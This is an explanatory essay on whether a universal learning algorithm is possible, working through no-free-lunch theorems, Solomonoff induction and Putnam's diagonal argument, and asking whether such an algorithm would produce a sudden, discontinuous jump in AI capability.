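# Whether a universal learning algorithm is possible, and whether finding one would cause a sudden jump in AI capability

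## What a universal learner is, and what counts as a sudden jump

A universal learning algorithm, or universal learner, is a procedure that would learn well from data in every domain without anyone redesigning it for each one. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a theoretical version, a scheme for predicting any pattern that a computer could generate. Some people who expect abrupt progress in artificial intelligence (AI) think that intelligence rests on one fairly simple general method, and that finding it would almost immediately put a single system ahead of current methods in almost every domain.

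That expectation combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. A universal learner might be possible but be developed gradually over several decades. AI capability might also jump suddenly because of a discovery that helps in only a few fields.

### Learners and their biases

Here, a learner is any procedure that takes data and returns predictions or decisions for cases not in that data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses oatmeal as an example. Suppose that before eating a bowl, someone can check whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible kinds of bowl. They taste six of the eight, dislike all six, and give the results to a learner. These six are the training data. The other two, used to score the learner's predictions, are the test data.

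There are four ways to label the two untasted kinds, and all four fit the six tastings. One learner might predict that both will be unpleasant, and another that both will be delicious. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one pattern over another when both fit the data. Every learner needs one, because it has to return some answer.

Suppose a cook builds a learner that assumes smell alone decides whether oats are good. It can then label all eight kinds after two tastings, one of a smelly bowl and one of an odourless bowl. This method is specialised because its design assumes a fact about one domain, which reduces the data it needs. But if colour alone decides, the learner gets four of the eight kinds wrong, however the two tastings turn out.

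Many standard learning algorithms are general only in a qualified sense. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, they need both data and a model, which is a set of candidate patterns chosen for the task. The algorithm stays the same across applications, but a person supplies a new bias for each one by choosing the model. A universal learner would have to work without a person making that choice.

### Three senses of "universal"

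The theory of prediction gives "universal" two exact meanings. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a predictor that receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and gives a probability for the next digit. He calls it universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the correct ones on every pattern that a computer program could generate. On the sequence 010101..., the probability it gives to the right digit must approach 1. If the digits come from a coin that lands on 1 70% of the time, its probability for 1 must approach 0.7. Because convergence concerns only the long run, a predictor can predict badly for the first billion digits and still be universally reliable.

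Universal optimality compares a predictor with its rivals instead of with the truth. The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A predictor that gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 3/4 loses about 0.415 bits. A predictor's regret against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's total loss on the same data. If these two predictors gave the same probabilities to the outcomes for 100 digits, the first would have a regret of about 58.5 bits against the second. A predictor is universally optimal if its regret against each computable rival stays below a fixed number, whatever the data and however long the sequence. That number may be large, and it may differ from rival to rival.

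A reliable predictor has no guarantee of doing well on data that no program could have generated. An optimal predictor will still do almost as well as the best computable predictor, though even that one may do badly. Sterkenburg shows that no computable predictor meets either standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) are more hopeful. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, they use the same body of theory to argue for a universal bias that would let one algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains.

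The remaining sense is less tidy and closer to everyday use. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given what was built into it and how much experience it has. On this view, skill alone proves little, because designers can produce it by supplying enough training data. With unlimited data, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else.

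Chollet rejects absolute universality, using humans as his example. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Human intelligence is broad, but its breadth reflects the tasks evolution fitted it for. A system could match or exceed that breadth and still be poor at most conceivable problems.

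This kind of generality can be partly measured. The organisation ARC Prize runs a series of tests descended from one that Chollet proposed. It scores systems on small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that the model used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out the enormous amount of training that came before, which Chollet's definition would include.

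Forecasts of abrupt progress need a universal learner in something like Chollet's sense. The fullest recent case for them is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He imagines a single AI design whose copies could take up industrial design, or steer an unfamiliar robot, by working out how to do it, much as a person does. Convergence in the long run would not guarantee this ability, since a learner might converge on every computable pattern but need more data than anyone could collect. A limit on regret helps only if it is small when regret is measured against the rivals that matter. Byrnes's system would also only have to learn the tasks that people care about, not every computable pattern. A proof that no runnable predictor is universally reliable therefore does not refute his forecast, and a proof that an ideal predictor exists in theory does little to support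 it.

### Measuring a jump

One way to define a sudden jump is to compare it with the technology's earlier progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth), from the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals.

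AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have really passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical cases, calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust only if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks an established trend. A 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs equalled a little over five years of earlier progress, so it doesn't count as even moderate.

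The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the trend the researcher fits to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, and 11 or 13 years ahead if the earlier growth followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve. The field's earlier pace also matters. A new method that cuts the computing needed for a given result tenfold is worth about two years of progress if efficiency had been tripling every year, and about ten if it had been rising by 26% a year. Fast progress that stays on a steep trend is therefore not a discontinuity, even if it feels dramatic to the people living through it.

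AI Impacts also excludes measures that go from zero to something, since the first example of anything is an infinite increase in the number of such things. The first universal learner would therefore count as a discontinuity only if it moved some measure on which people were already making progress.

### Three kinds of jump

Writers on AI use the word "jump" for at least three different events, and evidence for one easily passes for evidence of another.

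A single learner can improve abruptly as its data or computing grows, without anyone discovering a new method. The cook's learner does this on a tiny scale. However many smelly bowls it has seen, it has no basis for judging the odourless ones, but then one odourless bowl determines its answer for four kinds at once.

A jump can also be a gap in performance between two learners that use the same amount of computing. Byrnes points to a 2020 comparison of LSTMs, an older type of neural network for handling text, and transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Plotting prediction error against computing gives a different curve for each design, so the error at a given amount of computing depends on the design.

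AI Impacts measures discontinuities as jumps over calendar time, which depend on what people do as well as on algorithms. If developers raise their budgets slowly, a learner's abrupt improvement may be spread over years. A large gap between an old and a new method may be the result of fifty small refinements. A company that suddenly spends a hundred times more can produce a jump without any new method.

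The puzzle games show how hard it is to tell the three apart from outside. The best AI systems scored below 1% on them in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change". The scores show a jump over six months, but not how much of it came from a better method and how much from more computing. The software around the model also affects the score, which rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same reasoning setting once OpenAI's own tools preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

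### The one-algorithm argument

The argument linking universal learners to sudden jumps is an old one in discussions of AI risk, where much of the reasoning spread through conversation. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) introduced AI Impacts' collection of such arguments, partly to get them written down. According to the collection's entry "One algorithm", people might discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps in one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress on some measure that people care about. Intelligence, or something close enough to it, may be such a technology. AI Impacts' reasons for thinking so include that evolution found intelligence relatively quickly, and that a large class of intellectual work might require little more than the mental moves needed to play the board game Go.

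That statement leaves a good deal implicit. With the help of Byrnes's longer version, the argument comes to four premises:

1. A simple general method exists that would beat current methods across a wide range of tasks.
2. Nobody has found it yet.
3. Incomplete versions of it are weak, so most of the gain comes at once, when the last pieces are in place.
4. Running costs, training time and competitors do not absorb the gain.

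A learning method can outperform the others on an equal budget without causing a sudden jump in AI capability over time. It causes a jump if its early versions are weak and nothing offsets its advantage.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such a method exists. Theorems about learning set limits on what any method could do. Experiments can test whether one inductive bias works for many kinds of data, and can compare general systems with specialised ones on the same task. Byrnes relies heavily on evidence from the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* calls this the "universal learner" hypothesis and contrasts it with the view that the brain is a patchwork of evolved mechanisms. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from Neural Networks and Deep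 Learning, warns against ruling out a simple explanation just because the brain looks complicated, since the diversity of life looked complicated too and turned out to come from natural selection.

AI Impacts notes that the argument depends on whether anyone has already found the method. If deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the one algorithm, the remaining task is mostly to gather enough hardware, which would traditionally suggest gradual progress. Byrnes holds that large language models lack the simple core he has in mind. Some researchers are betting large sums on a similar hunch, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes work on alternatives to the transformer design. The relevant evidence is how efficiently present systems learn unfamiliar tasks, and where specialised methods or people still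 beat them.

Byrnes's forecast depends heavily on the premise about incomplete versions. He thinks most of the work on a brain-like AI will come before it looks relevant to anyone, and that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will then separate it from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every domain. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) predicts that a new approach will start where language models stop and progress at the same rate. Mathematical models and small experiments in which a learner improves abruptly are only indirectly relevant, because they mostly vary the amount of data or training while keeping the design complete. The history of how earlier methods matured is more directly relevant.

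Byrnes expects a human-level system to need something like one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training, and perhaps a couple of weeks to train from scratch to adult level. A method that needed a large data centre and a year of training would give rivals time to respond. The evidence on this premise is mostly historical, covering how much computing earlier methods saved and how long those savings took to reach systems that people used.

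## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they assume about data

The best-known mathematical objection to a universal learner comes from the no-free-lunch theorems. Some show that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. Others show that every learner fails on some problem that another learner could solve. If these results ruled out a method that does well across the tasks people care about, the first premise of the one-algorithm argument would be false. The basic proof is a short counting argument that shows where an assumption about data comes in.

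### The proof by counting

In the earlier example of eight kinds of oatmeal, each kind is either tasty or unpleasant, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible labellings. After a learner has seen the labels of six kinds, four labellings still fit, and it has to predict the labels of the other two.

Suppose the learner predicts that both will be unpleasant. It gets two right in one of the four labellings, one right in two of them, and none right in the last. On average it gets one of the two right, or 50%:

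(2 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1

Any other pair of predictions earns the same four scores in a different order.

Letting the learner's predictions depend on the six labels doesn't help. The 256 labellings fall into 64 groups of four, one group for each way of labelling the six seen kinds. The learner averages 50% within every group, so it averages 50% over all 256.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the labellings that fit a learner's data. With N cases, L possible labels and m cases already seen, there are L^(N−m) such labellings. For any unseen case, L^(N−m−1) of them give each possible label, so a prediction is right in one labelling out of every L. In their example, a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and a learner has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion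 functions fit these observations. Most people would guess that the function maps 0 to 0, but as many of these functions map 0 to 9 as map it to 0.

All learners have the same distribution of mistakes across the possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone predicting each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is true both of a learner that expects the past to continue and of one that expects it to reverse.

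### The main versions

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, in which a learner receives labelled examples and has to label new cases. He measured error only on cases the learner had not seen. Most of learning theory also counts the cases it has seen, so a learner can score well by memorising. A learner that memorises six oatmeal labels and guesses the other two scores 87.5% on average over all eight kinds, but only 50% on the two it has not seen.

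Wolpert's result also covers cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. A researcher hides part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the worst candidate. Both procedures turn training data into predictions, so both count as learners, and they perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

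Learners tie when a prediction is scored only as right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that some learners beat others under different penalties, such as squared error. Log loss is another exception. If an unseen bowl is equally likely to be tasty or unpleasant, a learner that gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit. One that gives 3/4 to either outcome loses 0.415 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, which averages about 1.21. Under log loss and an even average, the best learner therefore always gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, whatever the data.

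Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the idea to optimisation, where an algorithm tries inputs one at a time to find one with a good value, and can use the values found so far to choose what to try next. Every algorithm that never repeats an input does equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning values to inputs. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that if n of X inputs are good enough, the expected number of tries needed to find one is (X + 1) ÷ (n + 1). Finding the single best of a million inputs therefore takes any such algorithm about 500,000 tries on average.

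Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a worst-case version, which concerns a single problem rather than an average over problems. If a learner sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, then on some problem its expected error over all inputs, seen and unseen, is at least 1/4, even though another learner makes no errors on that problem. The 1/4 comes from the same kind of counting. Suppose all inputs are equally common. The learner has not seen at least half of them, and it gets half of those wrong on average over all labellings. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so its error on at least one labelling must be that high. A learner that makes no errors on that problem exists trivially, because it can ignore its data and always return the labelling that happens to be correct.

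Under the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, when every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the inputs of any problem in it always gives a problem in the set.

Igel and Toussaint illustrate this with four inputs, each worth 0 or 1. The set of four problems in which exactly one input is worth 1 is closed, because shuffling only moves the 1. Finding the 1 takes 2.5 tries on average, whatever order the inputs are tried in. Adding a fifth problem, in which the first and second inputs are both worth 1, means the set is no longer closed, because it lacks the other problems with two 1s. Finding a 1 now takes 2.2 tries on average when the inputs are tried from first to last, and 2.6 when they are tried from last to first.

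Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derive a formula for their number. For eight inputs with two possible values, it gives 511 closed sets out of 2^256 − 1, or about 4 in 10^75. That alone proves little, because real problems are not chosen at random and the closed sets might have been the important ones. Igel and Toussaint argue more convincingly that practical problems usually have some notion of neighbouring inputs, with limits on how sharply values can change between neighbours. Shuffling the inputs can put the highest value next to the lowest, so a set of problems that obeys such a limit is not closed. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Maurice Clerc that algorithms do not all tie on certain classes of continuous functions. When a set is not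 closed, the only guarantee is that some algorithms will differ on some measure. This difference, which Igel and Toussaint call a "Free Appetizer", may be tiny.

### What the even average assumes

The counting proof gives every labelling the same weight. This is equivalent to labelling each case by tossing a fair coin, where earlier tosses give no information about later ones. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Learning is impossible in such a world, so all learners perform equally well on average.

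Real data look very different from coin tosses, as another count shows. Write a labelling of N cases as a string of N binary digits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print a million 1s, but a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. Programs are themselves strings of binary digits, so there are few short ones. The number of programs that are at least k bits shorter than the labelling is

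1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−k) = 2^(N−k+1) − 1

Each program outputs at most one labelling, and there are 2^N labellings, so fewer than one labelling in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by k bits. For k = 100, the fraction is below 2^−99, or less than two in a million trillion trillion.

A hundred bits is a small saving. If a dataset has a million yes-or-no labels and 60% of them are "no", a standard code can use that imbalance alone to shorten the list by about 29,000 bits. A learner can use it too: if the unseen cases have the same imbalance, always answering "no" will be right about 60% of the time. So even a simple regularity puts a dataset in a class that gets almost no weight when all possible datasets are weighted equally.

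One bias may still not suit all real problems. For 1,000 cases, there can be almost 2^901 labellings that can be shortened by 100 bits, and they need not share any pattern that a practical learner could find. A universal learner in Chollet's sense is possible only if real domains have regularities in common. We can find out how far they do only by measuring real data and real learners.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that some problems may be more likely than others and says he never meant to recommend the even average as a description of the world. A learner's expected performance is the sum of its scores on all problems, each multiplied by the problem's probability, so it depends on how well the learner's strengths match the problems that actually occur. He objects that knowing the probabilities are uneven doesn't tell anyone which learner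 to use. The learners tie again if one also averages evenly over all the ways the probabilities could be distributed.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this repeats the disputed assumption at a higher level. Wolpert puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers one learner to another, but they argue that it falls on him, because he has given no reason to weight problems evenly or to suppose that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems at all. Their objection is convincing against the claim that all learners are equivalent, but it doesn't affect the worst-case version of the theorem, which requires only that each learner do badly on at least one problem.

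### Uneven weights and uneven data

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the even average with one based on Solomonoff induction, which favours simple problems by giving more weight to labellings that short programs can produce. With these weights, some learner has an expected error below 50% if the number of unseen cases is fixed and the total number of cases is large enough.

Their proof uses a single pattern, the labelling in which every case is a 1. This labelling has such a short program that its weight stays above a fixed level, however many cases there are. Labellings that match it on every seen case but differ on an unseen one have weights that shrink towards zero as the number of cases grows. So a learner that has seen only 1s does better than chance by predicting more of them. On any other training data, it can make a constant guess that does no worse than chance.

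Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it shows that the error falls below 50% but not that it falls far below. They also give an example in which a preference for simplicity fails badly. Sixteen cases are numbered 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight cases finds that every label is 0. The simplest pattern that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining cases. A random sample would very probably have revealed the true pattern, so even a learner with a suitable bias needs representative data.

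Wolpert is right that results of this kind are logically consistent with his own, since they assume a particular weighting and then find that some learners do better under it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the weighting by arguing that the world clearly has a lot of structure, and that Solomonoff induction assumes some structure without specifying which type.

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, study a different kind of unevenness. They leave the weighting of problems alone and ask what happens when some inputs turn up much more often than others. They measure this with Rényi entropy, a family of quantities that are largest when all inputs are equally common. Its exponential works as an effective number of inputs. For one member of the family, with q1, q2 and so on as the probabilities of the inputs, that number is

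(√q1 + √q2 + …)²

The effective number of inputs is 100 when a hundred inputs are equally common. If one input occurs 90% of the time and the other 99 split the remaining 10% equally, the effective number is about 17.

Suzuki and Wang prove that an amount of data roughly proportional to this number is enough to bring a learner's error on its training data close to its error on new data. Their result holds for models of any size, as long as the learner is deterministic and ignores the order of its examples. They also prove a matching no-free-lunch theorem. For any n and any learner that sees at most n examples, there is a problem with an effective number of inputs no greater than 2n on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. The proof applies the textbook theorem to 2n equally common inputs.

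Uneven data therefore make the problem smaller, but the theorem still applies. The guarantee is also limited, because a learner's errors can be equally bad on old and new data. A learner with that much data will also have seen many of the common inputs already, so the result offers little help with the unfamiliar cases a universal learner would have to handle. Suzuki and Wang add that their theory cannot explain the success of actual large models, because estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as learning does.

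### Whether experience can supply the bias

Wolpert argues that the theorems also apply to choosing biases because they have worked before. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's have usually done better. One observer predicts that Smith's will keep doing better, and another predicts that Jones's will now do better. Both observers are learners whose training data are the past contests, so their predictions are equally accurate on average over all possible worlds. This holds even if Jones's algorithms search at random.

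Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into a theorem about meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Suppose a diner visits ten towns, each with its own pattern of tasty and unpleasant oatmeal, and learns the full pattern in nine. The tenth town has 256 possible patterns. If we treat each town as a single case and its whole pattern as a single label, the original proof applies with 256 labels instead of two. All 256 patterns remain equally represented among the possibilities, so knowing the other nine towns' patterns doesn't help the diner predict the tenth.

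The argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Each day the creatures receive one number, and only those that return the same number survive. After three days, all the survivors have answered three inputs correctly. If the original population contained every function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will pass on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection can produce creatures that generalise only if functions that generalise were already more common in the starting population. They suggest this was probably the case in nature, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

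This argument shows that no learner can justify its bias from data alone. It applies equally to specialised methods and to the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow, and it is close to David Hume's problem of induction. Someone who already trusts experience in engineering and medicine has no special reason to distrust it when a general learner keeps succeeding in new domains. The theorem does rule out a learner that starts with no bias and learns everything from data, including how to generalise.

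### Learners that take their bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think much of the puzzle comes from treating every learning algorithm as a fixed rule that turns data into predictions. They call such a rule data-only, and they call an algorithm model-dependent if the user also has to supply the candidate patterns. Bayesian learning is model-dependent because its output is undefined without a prior, which assigns probabilities to the candidates before any data arrive.

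This allows a more modest justification. Suppose a cook supplies six candidate patterns for oatmeal, and in each pattern a single feature decides the taste. If one of the six is correct, three well-chosen tastings are enough to identify it. A learner that picks the candidate with the fewest errors will then find it, while one that picks the candidate with the most errors will not. The first learner is better relative to the cook's assumption, even though the two tie over all 256 labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation in the same way.

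They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's point about Hume. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. The cook relies on a belief about oatmeal, and a doctor on beliefs about a disease. Neither has to believe that the universe as a whole is easy to learn.

This defence is harder to apply to a universal learner, because no person supplies its candidate patterns. If a machine chooses them from data, the whole procedure is again a rule that uses only data, and it must have a bias of its own. That bias has to suit oatmeal, diseases and everything else the machine will face. Anyone who predicts such a machine is therefore making a broad claim about the world, though a much weaker one than a claim about all possible problems.

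### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the intelligence explosion

Chollet brought the theorem into the debate about abrupt progress in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, and cited the theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He thought human intelligence is specialised in being human, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

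Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had long warned of an intelligence explosion, replied that December. He objected that the theorem averages over worlds that are almost all disorderly, while the real world is highly regular. He also argued that humans are more general than chimpanzees in an important sense, since they have learned to do things, such as travelling to the Moon, that their ancestors never had to do. In his view, an AI could be more general still without doing better than chance on problems that never arise.

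Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. When performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems, humans, chimpanzees and coin flips all do equally well. If that were a reason to doubt that a machine could far outperform people, it would be an equally good reason to doubt that people outperform chimpanzees. Chollet's octopus example raises a better question about how far a bias that evolved for one way of life carries over to others, but answering it requires evidence about brains and bodies. Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a person's surroundings and culture as well as the brain, and that argument doesn't rely on the theorem.

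Yudkowsky's reply shows only that a broadly useful bias is possible. Current methods already exploit many of the world's regularities, and a new general method would have to exploit them better to satisfy the first premise of the one-algorithm argument. The theorems also do not show how suddenly such a method would arrive. They define a learner as a finished rule for turning data into predictions, and leave out how much computation it uses and how well its unfinished versions worked.

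## What universal prediction guarantees, and why it cannot be computed

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner cannot get all of its bias from data, but it can start with many biases and shift weight towards those that predict well. A predictor that works this way is called a mixture, and its total loss is never much higher than that of the best predictor it contains. Solomonoff induction is a mixture of all computer programs. Its guarantees come close to those of an ideal universal learner, but no computer can run it.

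### Building a mixture

Suppose a mixture has two members that predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. The first gives each digit a probability of 1/2, as if it were a fair coin toss. The second gives probability 1 to the sequence 010101.... The builder assigns each member a starting weight, and the weights must add up to no more than 1. In this example, the first member starts with 3/4 and the second with 1/4.

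The mixture's probability for a digit is the weighted average of its members' probabilities. For an opening 0, it is

3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8

If a 0 appears, the mixture multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to 0, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The coin-tosser now has weight 3/5 and the alternator 2/5, so the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 7/10. If the alternation continues, the mixture's next two probabilities for the correct digit are about 0.79 and 0.86. If the alternation ever fails, the alternator's weight drops to zero and the mixture gives each digit a probability of 1/2 from then on.

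The four probabilities for 0101 multiply to 19/64. The same number comes from averaging the members' probabilities for the whole string, which are 1/16 and 1:

3/4 × 1/16 + 1/4 × 1 = 19/64

This holds for any mixture. If member i has starting weight w_i and gives the whole string x a probability of p_i(x), then

mixture(x) = w_1 p_1(x) + w_2 p_2(x) + … ≥ w_i p_i(x)

because none of the terms is negative. A predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole string. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides therefore gives

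loss of mixture ≤ loss of member i + log(1/w_i)

So the mixture's regret against member i is at most log(1/w_i) for any string of any length. Sterkenburg uses this proof to show that a mixture of all computable predictors would be universally optimal. In the example, regret is at most 2 bits against the alternator and 0.415 bits against the coin-tosser. After 0101, regret against the alternator is 1.75 bits.

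### What the guarantee is worth

A mixture can have infinitely many members if their weights shrink fast enough. For example, we can give each member a binary code, with no code forming the beginning of another, and give a member with a k-bit code a weight of 2^−k. These weights never add up to more than 1. Since log2(1/2^−k) is k, the mixture's regret against any member is at most the length of that member's code in bits.

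If a specialist's description is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than the specialist in total. Over a million predictions, that is a negligible 0.001 bits per prediction. Over a thousand predictions, it is 1 bit per prediction, and a predictor that ignores the data and always answers 1/2 also meets that bound. For a specialist with a megabyte of code, or 8 million bits, the bound guarantees an average extra loss below 0.01 bits only after 800 million predictions.

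The mixture's regret can be this large. Suppose the data are a block of 1,000 coin tosses that repeats forever, and the specialist's code happens to contain the block. The specialist loses nothing, but the mixture will almost certainly lose about 1,000 bits on the first pass, because the earlier tosses don't help to predict the later ones. Once the block starts to repeat, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as the specialist.

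### When a universal predictor can win

No predictor has a lower expected log loss than one that uses the true probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.7 loses 0.881 bits per toss on average. One that gives it 0.8 loses 0.922 bits, and one that gives it 0.5 loses 1 bit. A universal predictor therefore cannot, on average, beat a specialized predictor whose assumptions are exactly right, although it may do better by chance on a particular run. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the universal predictor's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the process that generates the data.

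A universal predictor's lead over a specialist with wrong assumptions can grow without limit. On the sequence 010101..., a specialist that assumes fair coin tosses loses 1 bit per digit, while the two-member mixture never loses more than 2 bits in total. The mixture's lead is therefore at least N − 2 bits after N digits, or 998 bits after a thousand. If the same specialist predicts the 70% coin, its assumption is only slightly wrong. A universal predictor then gains about 0.119 bits per toss on average, once it has made up the extra bits it lost while learning the coin's bias.

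The long-run lead therefore depends on how much regularity the specialist misses, and the bound does not show how much existing methods miss.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's mixture contains every program. Suppose a universal computer, which can run any program, is given a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. Solomonoff's probability for a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string. A particular program of k bits is chosen with probability 2^−k, so strings that short programs can print get most of the probability.

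The mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous in 1970, and Sterkenburg calls the result the Solomonoff–Levin predictor. It is universally reliable. Its regret against any computable predictor is at most the length of that predictor's program plus a constant that depends on the choice of universal computer.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already argued in 1963 that no machine could do all this. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took the programme's aim to be a universal learning machine. Putnam thought it absurd that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

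The modern form of his proof starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence one digit at a time. The next digit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the actual digit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit on every digit. But the sequence is computable, because this procedure is a program for it. A second predictor that runs the program predicts every digit correctly and loses nothing. The first predictor therefore has regret against the second that grows without limit, and its probabilities never converge to the right ones.

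When we apply the recipe to the two-member mixture, the mixture gives an opening 0 a probability of 5/8, so the recipe writes 1. This eliminates the alternator, so the mixture gives 0 and 1 equal probability from then on. The recipe therefore writes 1 every time, and the mixture never learns the sequence 1111.... Adding a member that always predicts 1 would fix this, but the recipe would then produce a different sequence that the larger mixture fails to learn.

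A computer may only be able to approximate a probability, so it cannot always tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, avoids this problem by using approximations accurate to within 1/6. The predictor then gives the wrong digit a probability of more than 1/3 at every step, which is enough for the proof.

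Putnam believed that the argument did not apply to the method scientists use, which is to consider hypotheses as people propose them and accept the first on the list that fits the data. Sterkenburg replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a supply that includes them all would be incomputable. If an outside supply is allowed, a mixture can use it too. Both methods are better seen as recipes for building learners. For every computable pattern, either recipe can produce a learner that finds it, but each computable learner misses other patterns.

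### Why the ideal is computable only in the limit

The Solomonoff–Levin predictor escapes Putnam's argument because it is not computable. A computer can estimate the probability of a string by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−k whenever a k-bit program prints that string. The estimate never falls, and it approaches the true value. But some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general test can identify them, so there is no general way to calculate how far the estimate is below the true value.

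A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can go up or down. Suppose the programs that have finished so far give 010 a probability of 0.10 and 0101 a probability of 0.08, so the estimated chance that the next digit is 1 is 80%. If a slow program later prints 0100 and adds 0.06 to the probability of 010, the estimate falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.16, or 50%. If another then prints 0101 and adds 0.04 to both probabilities, the estimate rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.20, or 60%. The estimates eventually settle on the right value, which is what "computable in the limit" means, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

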